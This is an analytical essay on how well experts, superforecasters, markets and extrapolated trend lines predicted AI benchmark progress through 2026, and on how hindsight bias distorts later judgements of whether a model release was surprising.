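In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

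FrontierMath was the most striking case. Todd gives the best score as 94% by September 2026. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025 and recalls predicting 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. LEAP's own report gives the group medians. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked for the best score by the end of three different years:

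| End of year | Public median | Expert median | Experts' 75th percentile (median answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 31% | 41% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% |
| 2030 | 50% | 75% | 93% |

The score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, just inside the typical expert's range. By September 2026 it had passed the typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030.

Todd's 32% does not fit this table, because the question did not cover 2026. It is slightly above the expert median for 2025, but well below the average of the 2025 and 2027 medians, used here as an estimate for 2026. Todd may have remembered the wrong year. If the forecast was for 2025, it was about 9 points too low, not 62.

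The test also changed on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI had earlier known of errors in only 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. If even a quarter of the faulty problems were impossible to get right because of their answer keys, a perfect model could have scored only about 89% on the old version. The repairs may therefore explain part of the rise from 41% to 94%, but they cannot explain most of it.

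LEAP's forecasts for programming were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and 14% about two. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of about three problems is weaker evidence that experts underestimated progress than a four-year error suggests.

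The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons in spring 2026, when much more evidence was available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. LEAP told participants that the longest 80% time horizon so far was 1.5 hours and asked them to forecast the record at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours.

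An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. The newer doubling time of 131 days would have given about 5.8 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

### Why the two surveys give different pictures

Much of the apparent advantage of AI Digest's respondents over LEAP's panel comes from comparing forecasts for different years. For the end of 2025, the median FrontierMath forecast was 40% in AI Digest's survey and 31% among LEAP's experts, so LEAP was too low but not absurdly so. LEAP's much larger miss was for 2026, and AI Digest asked only about 2025.

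LEAP's forecast for 2025 is still odd, because the panel made it about half a year after AI Digest's and should have known more. The likely reason is that LEAP gave its panel a lower starting point. AI Digest's later respondents had seen OpenAI announce a score of 24% for o3, while LEAP's panel was shown the best score from Epoch AI's own tests, 19% for o4-mini in April 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that one participant thought o3 or o4-mini could already exceed 30% with enough computing power, but most of the panel probably started from the 19%.

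The two groups of forecasters also differed. LEAP's 339 experts included economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and many were senior people with no particular reason to follow every model release. AI Digest's readers followed releases more closely, which probably helped them. Being more optimistic in general did not help, since AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

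Forecasters in 2025 also disagreed about whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. Todd admits to often choosing numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, and to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

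Todd's forecasting record is better than the article's tone suggests. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts had ranges that contained the result, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. LEAP asks forecasters for 25th and 75th percentiles, and the range between them should contain the result half the time. If Todd's ranges were of this kind, three out of five is about right, though five forecasts are too few to show much.

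Most forecasters had expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. But revenue again exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

A group's median also hides how much its members disagree. Across LEAP's questions, about half the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. About 23% of the experts had expected models to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only the timing of the result surprised them.

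### People against extrapolation

In the 2022 tournament, the typical forecaster did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The comparison covered 38 questions on subjects including climate technology and nuclear weapons. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so the comparison does not show that simple rules are best for AI.

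Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, provide a more direct test. In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026 that came entirely from fitted curves. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings that leading models had earned from voters on Chatbot Arena:

rating = c × t + d,

where t is the release date. They then fitted an S-curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores:

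score = σ(e × rating + f).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(e × c × t + e × d + f). This is an S-curve over time, so the method has the same form as fitting one directly to release dates. But going through ratings allows more data to be used to estimate the rate of progress, because many more models have ratings than have scores on a new benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after testing six methods on older data by expanding-window cross-validation, which Epoch AI later used for its eight curves. Across 38 models and six benchmarks, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points with ratings as the middle step and 12.5 with scores predicted directly from dates. Replacing the ratings with a single number that summarises each model's results on many benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but too few leading models had the necessary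 scores.

The people in the AI Digest survey forecast three of the same benchmarks at about the same time:

| Benchmark | Fitted curves | AI Digest median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the curves were slightly closer than the people's forecasts, but both were too high on software and too low on hacking. On RE-Bench, the people's forecasts were nearly right and the curve was far too low. One reason is that Pimpale and colleagues had no data from well-optimised agents on RE-Bench, so they could only forecast how models would do with a basic setup. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a better setup raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% with their simple tools to 62% with the best public ones.

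They had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the new practice of giving models more computation when they answer. People who had read about o1 and o3 could take that into account, and some of the higher forecasts for RE-Bench relied on reasoning models continuing to improve.

On FrontierMath, however, extrapolation would have given the LEAP panel good warning. Murphy and colleagues note that the best score rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. A straight line through those two points in log-odds gives 54% for December 2025 and 92% for September 2026. The December figure is 13 points too high, a slightly larger error than that of the expert median, 31%. The September figure is almost exactly right, apart from the change of test, while interpolating between the expert medians gives about 40%.

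Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and this calculation benefits from hindsight. Still, many experts who gave low forecasts had written that the fastest progress was over, or that language models could not do advanced mathematics. Such reasons may justify departing from a trend, but here the trend was more accurate than their forecasts.

### AI 2027 and other detailed scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and escape human control. According to Todd, the project has estimated that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. This makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, though many readers had dismissed it as science fiction.

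The forecasters judged the overall pace themselves, however, and parts of the scenario have moved at different speeds. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. *AI 2027* also described the course of events its forecasters considered most likely, which was faster than their median expectation, so a pace of 70% to 90% is not evidence that they were overconfident.

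Surprisal is not very useful for scoring a whole scenario. If a scenario contains twenty independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is only about 1%. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a complete story is bound to get many things wrong.

In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly predicted that developers would make models work longer before answering instead of simply making them bigger, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds and new chip factories to ease the shortage by 2024, but neither happened. The correct predictions are impressive for 2021, but he attached no probabilities to them, and reviewers can choose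 which claims to count after seeing the results.

The State of AI Report avoids part of this problem by listing its predictions separately and grading every one a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so a 48% hit rate could be an excellent record on unlikely events or a poor one on likely events. The authors found that their misses were more often errors of timing than of direction.

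### Achievements with no trend line

A benchmark score can rise a few points at a time, but an open mathematical problem is either solved or not. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate before the first solution, so they rely on judgement and analogies.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked, among other things, when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems. According to Todd, the researchers' median answer was about 2054. But Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation of that result could take several years.

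On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

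The median date was off by 28 years, but it does not show how unlikely the researchers thought an early solution was. Someone who expects a 50% chance of a solution by 2054, and the same chance each year until one is found, should give about a 4% chance to a solution by November 2026, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. The surprisal is about 4.5 bits, less than the superforecasters' surprisal for the Olympiad result.

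In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd's estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%. The result therefore had a surprisal of 3.3 bits for the median expert and 3.8 bits for Todd. Both considered it unlikely but clearly possible.

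The experts' shorter-range forecasts are close to those based on the historical record alone. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize was announced. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The match may be a coincidence, but many of the experts who gave low probabilities cited this record. Although it was a reasonable starting point for forecasting the progress of human mathematicians, it was a poor one for a technology whose mathematical ability was improving every few months.

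Other forecasts were low largely because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Some participants thought this made an official solution by 2027 almost impossible. A forecaster could have expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 and still have given a very low probability to an official solution by 2027. An analyst needs to know which event the forecaster had in mind before calculating surprisal from such an answer.

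Some evidence also supported higher probabilities. Many of the more optimistic participants cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might do so within a year or 18 months. Sceptics replied that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd had also expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and finding new ideas, but the gap turned out to be much smaller.

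Even in January 2026, Cotra listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year, including writing a paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Cotra expected to be wrong about roughly one of the five, which implies a probability of about 20% for each and a surprisal of 2.3 bits if AI did it.

All these numbers measure how surprising the proof was given what was known when the forecasts were made, not when the proof appeared. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a large collection of results on open problems that the company released on 6 October 2026, and Todd counts hundreds of important problems that AI had solved by then. Anyone who had followed those results should have thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November much more likely than experts in 2025 would have. Measuring how much more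 likely would require a forecast recorded in October.

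## Judging surprise once the outcome is known

Most releases have no recorded forecast to check against, so anyone who wants to know whether a model was expected has to rely on memory or on a trend line that somebody drew after seeing the result. Both can mislead because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe it was more predictable than it was.

### The experiments on hindsight bias

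The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented an outcome as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read a false ending.

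Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated it 5.8, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1.

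Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not known the outcome, they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points.

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates and to say which events they thought had happened. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks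 and 84% after three to six months.

The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the students' answers suggest a large distortion in memory. Students who had given an event a 20% chance typically remembered giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, and about 20% if they believed it had not. The 61% is a rough estimate because few unlikely events happened. Some did, though, including 10% of those that students had called impossible. Yet of the events students later remembered rating as unlikely, almost none had happened.

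Later research has mostly confirmed the bias but found it modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

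Direct replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. In one failure, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other is so similar in design and wording that it may use the same data.

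Even a modest hindsight bias can make an unlikely event seem much less surprising. If someone gave a release a 5% chance and later remembers giving it 15.8%, an increase equal to Fischhoff's average shift of 10.8 percentage points, the surprisal falls from 4.3 bits to 2.7.

### What reduces the bias

In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) recommend a method called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently before judging how predictable the outcome was. In one study, doctors who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though some bias remained. Two or three alternatives work best. People who struggle to think of ten may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

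Someone using this method to judge how surprising DeepSeek-V3 was might write down why a cheap model of that quality could have come from Google first, or could have arrived a year later. If both explanations are easy to write, the actual company and date were probably harder to predict than they now seem.

Roese and Vohs think expertise protects against hindsight bias mainly in fields with clear and frequent feedback, such as weather forecasting. People who follow AI get frequent feedback, but it is rarely clear, because they can disagree for months about whether a model beat the trend.

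Insiders can also misremember when they became confident. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people repeatedly estimated how likely an outcome was as they watched events unfold. Afterwards they remembered the rise and fall of their confidence quite accurately, but thought it had all happened earlier than it did. An engineer who became sure in March that a training run would succeed may therefore honestly remember being sure in January.

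### Drawing the trend line afterwards

A trend line looks more objective than a memory, but an analyst who already knows the result still has to choose a rate, a starting point and a set of models for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much these choices matter. Taking its estimated time horizon of 12 hours at face value, its lead is

months ahead = d × log₂(12 hours / starting horizon) − months since the starting model,

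where d is the doubling time in months. METR has published or inspired several estimates of d, and the starting model could be o3, released almost ten months earlier with a horizon of 121 minutes, or GPT-5, released six months earlier with 214 minutes.

| Doubling time | Months ahead, starting from o3 | Months ahead, starting from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original trend) | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 4.3 months (January 2026 revision) | 1.4 | 1.5 |
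| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The same model is either a huge leap or slightly late, depending on which rate is used. In February 2026 an analyst could have defended either of the first two rates, but nobody could have used the third, which came from later models and a new set of tasks. By November the third rate may have seemed the natural choice, much as the sentence about cautious officers seemed important to students who thought the British had won.

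Analysts can also change how surprising a release looks by choosing which models to compare it with. Claude Mythos Preview was five months ahead of earlier Claude models but only about one month ahead of the industry. A month after DeepSeek-V3's release, Amodei chose the rate, the time gap and the allowance for quality that he used to call its cost "on-trend".

Choosing among such options afterwards raises the same problem as running many tests and reporting one, but it is harder to correct because nobody knows how many options the analyst considered. Applying the same choices to other releases partly addresses this. The 3.6-month doubling time makes Opus 4.6 look ordinary, but it would put GPT-5 more than seven months behind a trend that starts from GPT-4. An analyst using that rate for Opus 4.6 has to explain when it began and why.

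### When a predictable result feels new

People can also be too surprised. A demonstration shows one impressive result without the smaller improvements that led up to it, so viewers may think the ability appeared suddenly. People who went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5 saw a jump that those who had used o3 did not.

There is less psychological evidence for this error than for hindsight bias. *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias* proposes that people use their feeling of surprise as a clue to how far an outcome was from their expectations. Strong surprise can then weaken hindsight bias or reverse it, making the outcome seem less predictable than it was.

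But vividness alone does not seem to have this effect. In an experiment by Roese and colleagues, computer animations of road accidents more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and diagrams, probably because an animation also explains the accident by showing how each movement led to the crash. Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes can also increase hindsight bias once people find a satisfying explanation for them.

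If AI releases work the same way, the same person may make both mistakes about one model. They may think it was unpredictable in the first week, then decide a few months later, after reading how the company trained it, that anyone could have predicted it.

### Debated releases are a biased sample

Most arguments about whether a model was on trend concern releases whose first results looked odd. Some of those results looked odd because of measurement error.

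Suppose models' true leads over the trend average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the first measurement adds an error with standard deviation σ. Then the best estimate of a model's true lead is

expected true lead = measured lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If models' true leads over the trend and the errors in measuring those leads both have a standard deviation of two months, a model first measured at six months ahead is probably only about three months ahead. If people debate only models measured at least four months ahead, they will debate about 8% of releases. The average measured lead of those models will be 5.3 months, but their average true lead will be 2.6 months.

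The same effect applies in the other direction to disappointing models. If a release attracts attention because its first scores are poor, its later scores should be higher on average. GPT-5's time horizon did rise when METR revised its tasks, but so did those of most other recent models, so the rise may have had little to do with bad luck in the first measurement.

Measured gaps can also grow, as Mythos Preview's lead in hacking did when Epoch AI used harder tests. Tests that are too easy can hide a lead instead of exaggerating it. The best protection against either problem is to measure again on new tasks that are hard enough to show how strong the model is, chosen without regard to its earlier results.

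### Who gains from each verdict

A developer looking for customers gains if its new model seems like a breakthrough. The same developer may prefer to tell regulators that a dangerous ability was expected. Rivals benefit if the model looks ordinary. Investors who own chip shares want a cheap model to be on trend, while those who have bet against the shares want it to be a break from the trend. Campaigners for regulation can use either verdict, because a break suggests that AI is getting out of control and an expected result suggests that companies saw a danger coming and did nothing.

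Responsibility for an outcome also affects whether people say they foresaw it. To explain conflicting findings, Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it all along. A security team caught unprepared by a new model would therefore have a reason to call the model unforeseeable, while a commentator would have a reason to call it obvious.

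None of this shows that a particular verdict is wrong. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham suspected that hindsight bias comes mainly from how people process information rather than from what they want to believe, so disinterested analysts need checking too. Motives are more useful for deciding how much weight to give a claim that nobody can verify. Cotra and Todd had little to gain from saying publicly that their own forecasts had been too low, so their accounts of what they had expected are easier to believe.

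### Recovering what people expected

An archived forecast is the best evidence of what its author expected, because the author can no longer adjust it. But forecasters answer only the questions somebody thought to ask, and a release often surprises people in a way no question covered.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, record expectations every day. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted the price histories of 1,568 events on the market Polymarket into probabilities. For a question with several possible answers, they divided each answer's price by the total. If three answers cost 55, 33 and 22 cents, the total is 110 cents and the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. They kept only events with enough trading on most days, since prices may be out of date when there is little trading.

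Markets also cover few of the questions that matter here. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that they offer only a small sample of general-interest questions and often have troublesome rules for settling bets. People began betting on Manifold in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A market on how much DeepSeek would spend to train its next model would probably attract fewer bettors.

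Share prices respond quickly and involve a lot of money, but they are hard to interpret. If a company's shares fall relative to the market on the day of an announcement, that shows investors lowered their estimate of its future profits. The fall in Nvidia's shares after R1 came out is good evidence that something surprised investors, but it does not show whether that was V3's cost, R1's abilities, or other investors' reactions. An unchanged price is also ambiguous, because investors may have expected the release or may think it won't affect profits.

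### Asking an older language model

A newer idea, which researchers call a backtest, is to use a language model whose training data end before the release. A model trained on text up to October 2024 should have no information about DeepSeek-V3, so a researcher could use it to estimate how likely such a release was. Unlike an archive, a backtest can cover questions that nobody asked at the time.

Later information is hard to keep out of a judgment made after the outcome is known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it can enter, including through the question itself. A researcher who asks in hindsight whether a Chinese company would match the best American models for less than $6 million by the end of 2024 probably chose those details because it happened. In one set of questions written from later news reports, Paleka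 and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could guess more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers from such clues. They judged that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

Search tools are another source of leaks. Web pages change without getting a new date, and modern search engines rank old pages using later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for Chinese AI companies limited to 2023 might similarly give DeepSeek too much prominence.

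A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about later events. But when researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting only events after the model's release.

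They also warn that a model may repeat human forecasts it has read. That makes the model's own skill harder to measure, but it matters much less here, where the purpose is to recover what people expected.

A model used as a baseline also has to be reasonably good at forecasting technical progress, and the results so far are discouraging. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, the best models were right 52.6% of the time after their cutoffs, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models also predicted advances too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost 36 months for GPT-4o. A baseline that predicts advances too late would make ordinary progress look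 surprising.

The yes-or-no results were about as poor for advances before the models' cutoffs as for later ones. Leaked knowledge therefore did not visibly help on those questions, but this offers little reassurance because the models could not reliably identify advances that had already happened.

Ye and colleagues had more success with general news events. They let 12 models search a collection of 18.8 million dated articles, limited to those published by the date of each forecast. Searching improved every model's forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. The best model scored 0.546, while market prices from the same dates scored 0.498. Where an active market exists, its past prices are therefore a better record than a model's reconstruction.

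Specialised AI forecasters have since become much better. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore had a surprisal of 4.3 bits, only slightly less than the 4.5 bits estimated from the December 2024 survey, although the forecasters had seen another year and a half of progress.

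For now, an older model is more useful for comparing releases than for judging a single one. If its probabilities tend to be too low for all releases, a 3% for one of them is weak evidence that it was surprising. But if the model gave 3% to that release and 30% to each of ten similar ones, that release was probably less expected than the others.

### When hindsight is learning

Some of what looks like hindsight bias is sensible. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and putting each ball back. The first four draws produce two of each colour, so the right forecast is a 50% chance that the fifth will be blue. If it is blue, the urn probably contains more blue balls than red, and someone who began by thinking every mix equally likely should now estimate that 57% are blue. They can reasonably conclude that a blue draw was more likely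 than they had forecast, even though 50% was the right forecast given what they knew at the time.

Learning may even cause some of the bias, because people who update their beliefs may have trouble remembering what they believed before. Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, had people estimate quantities such as the populations of countries. After learning some of the true values, people remembered their own earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but they also made better estimates for countries they had not yet seen.

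The same can happen with AI. The models that followed o1 showed that reasoning models improve quickly and fairly steadily, so o1's score now looks much less strange than it did in December 2024. Forecasters should use this discovery about AI progress. Roese and Vohs consider such knowledge useful for current and future decisions, but unfair to use when judging people who did not have it.

Much of the argument about surprise confuses the claim that a release was predicted with the claim that it was predictable in principle. A release was predicted if someone forecast it beforehand with a reasonably high probability. It was predictable in principle if a method and data available at the time would have produced such a forecast. The second claim is easier to make but much harder to test, because with many methods available at any time, one will nearly always turn out to have been right.

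For example, the straight line through two early FrontierMath scores came close to the September 2026 result using only data that were public in August 2025. The result was therefore in some sense predictable, but the typical expert did not predict it. To show that the method deserved trust at the time, one would have to apply it to many other benchmarks as they stood in August 2025 and count its failures as well. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the fitted curves that Pimpale and colleagues published in advance were too high.

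A claim that a result was predictable also has to state who could have predicted it. If OpenAI's staff recorded an accurate estimate of GPT-6.2 Astra's loss before training finished, the loss was predictable, and was predicted, only inside the company.
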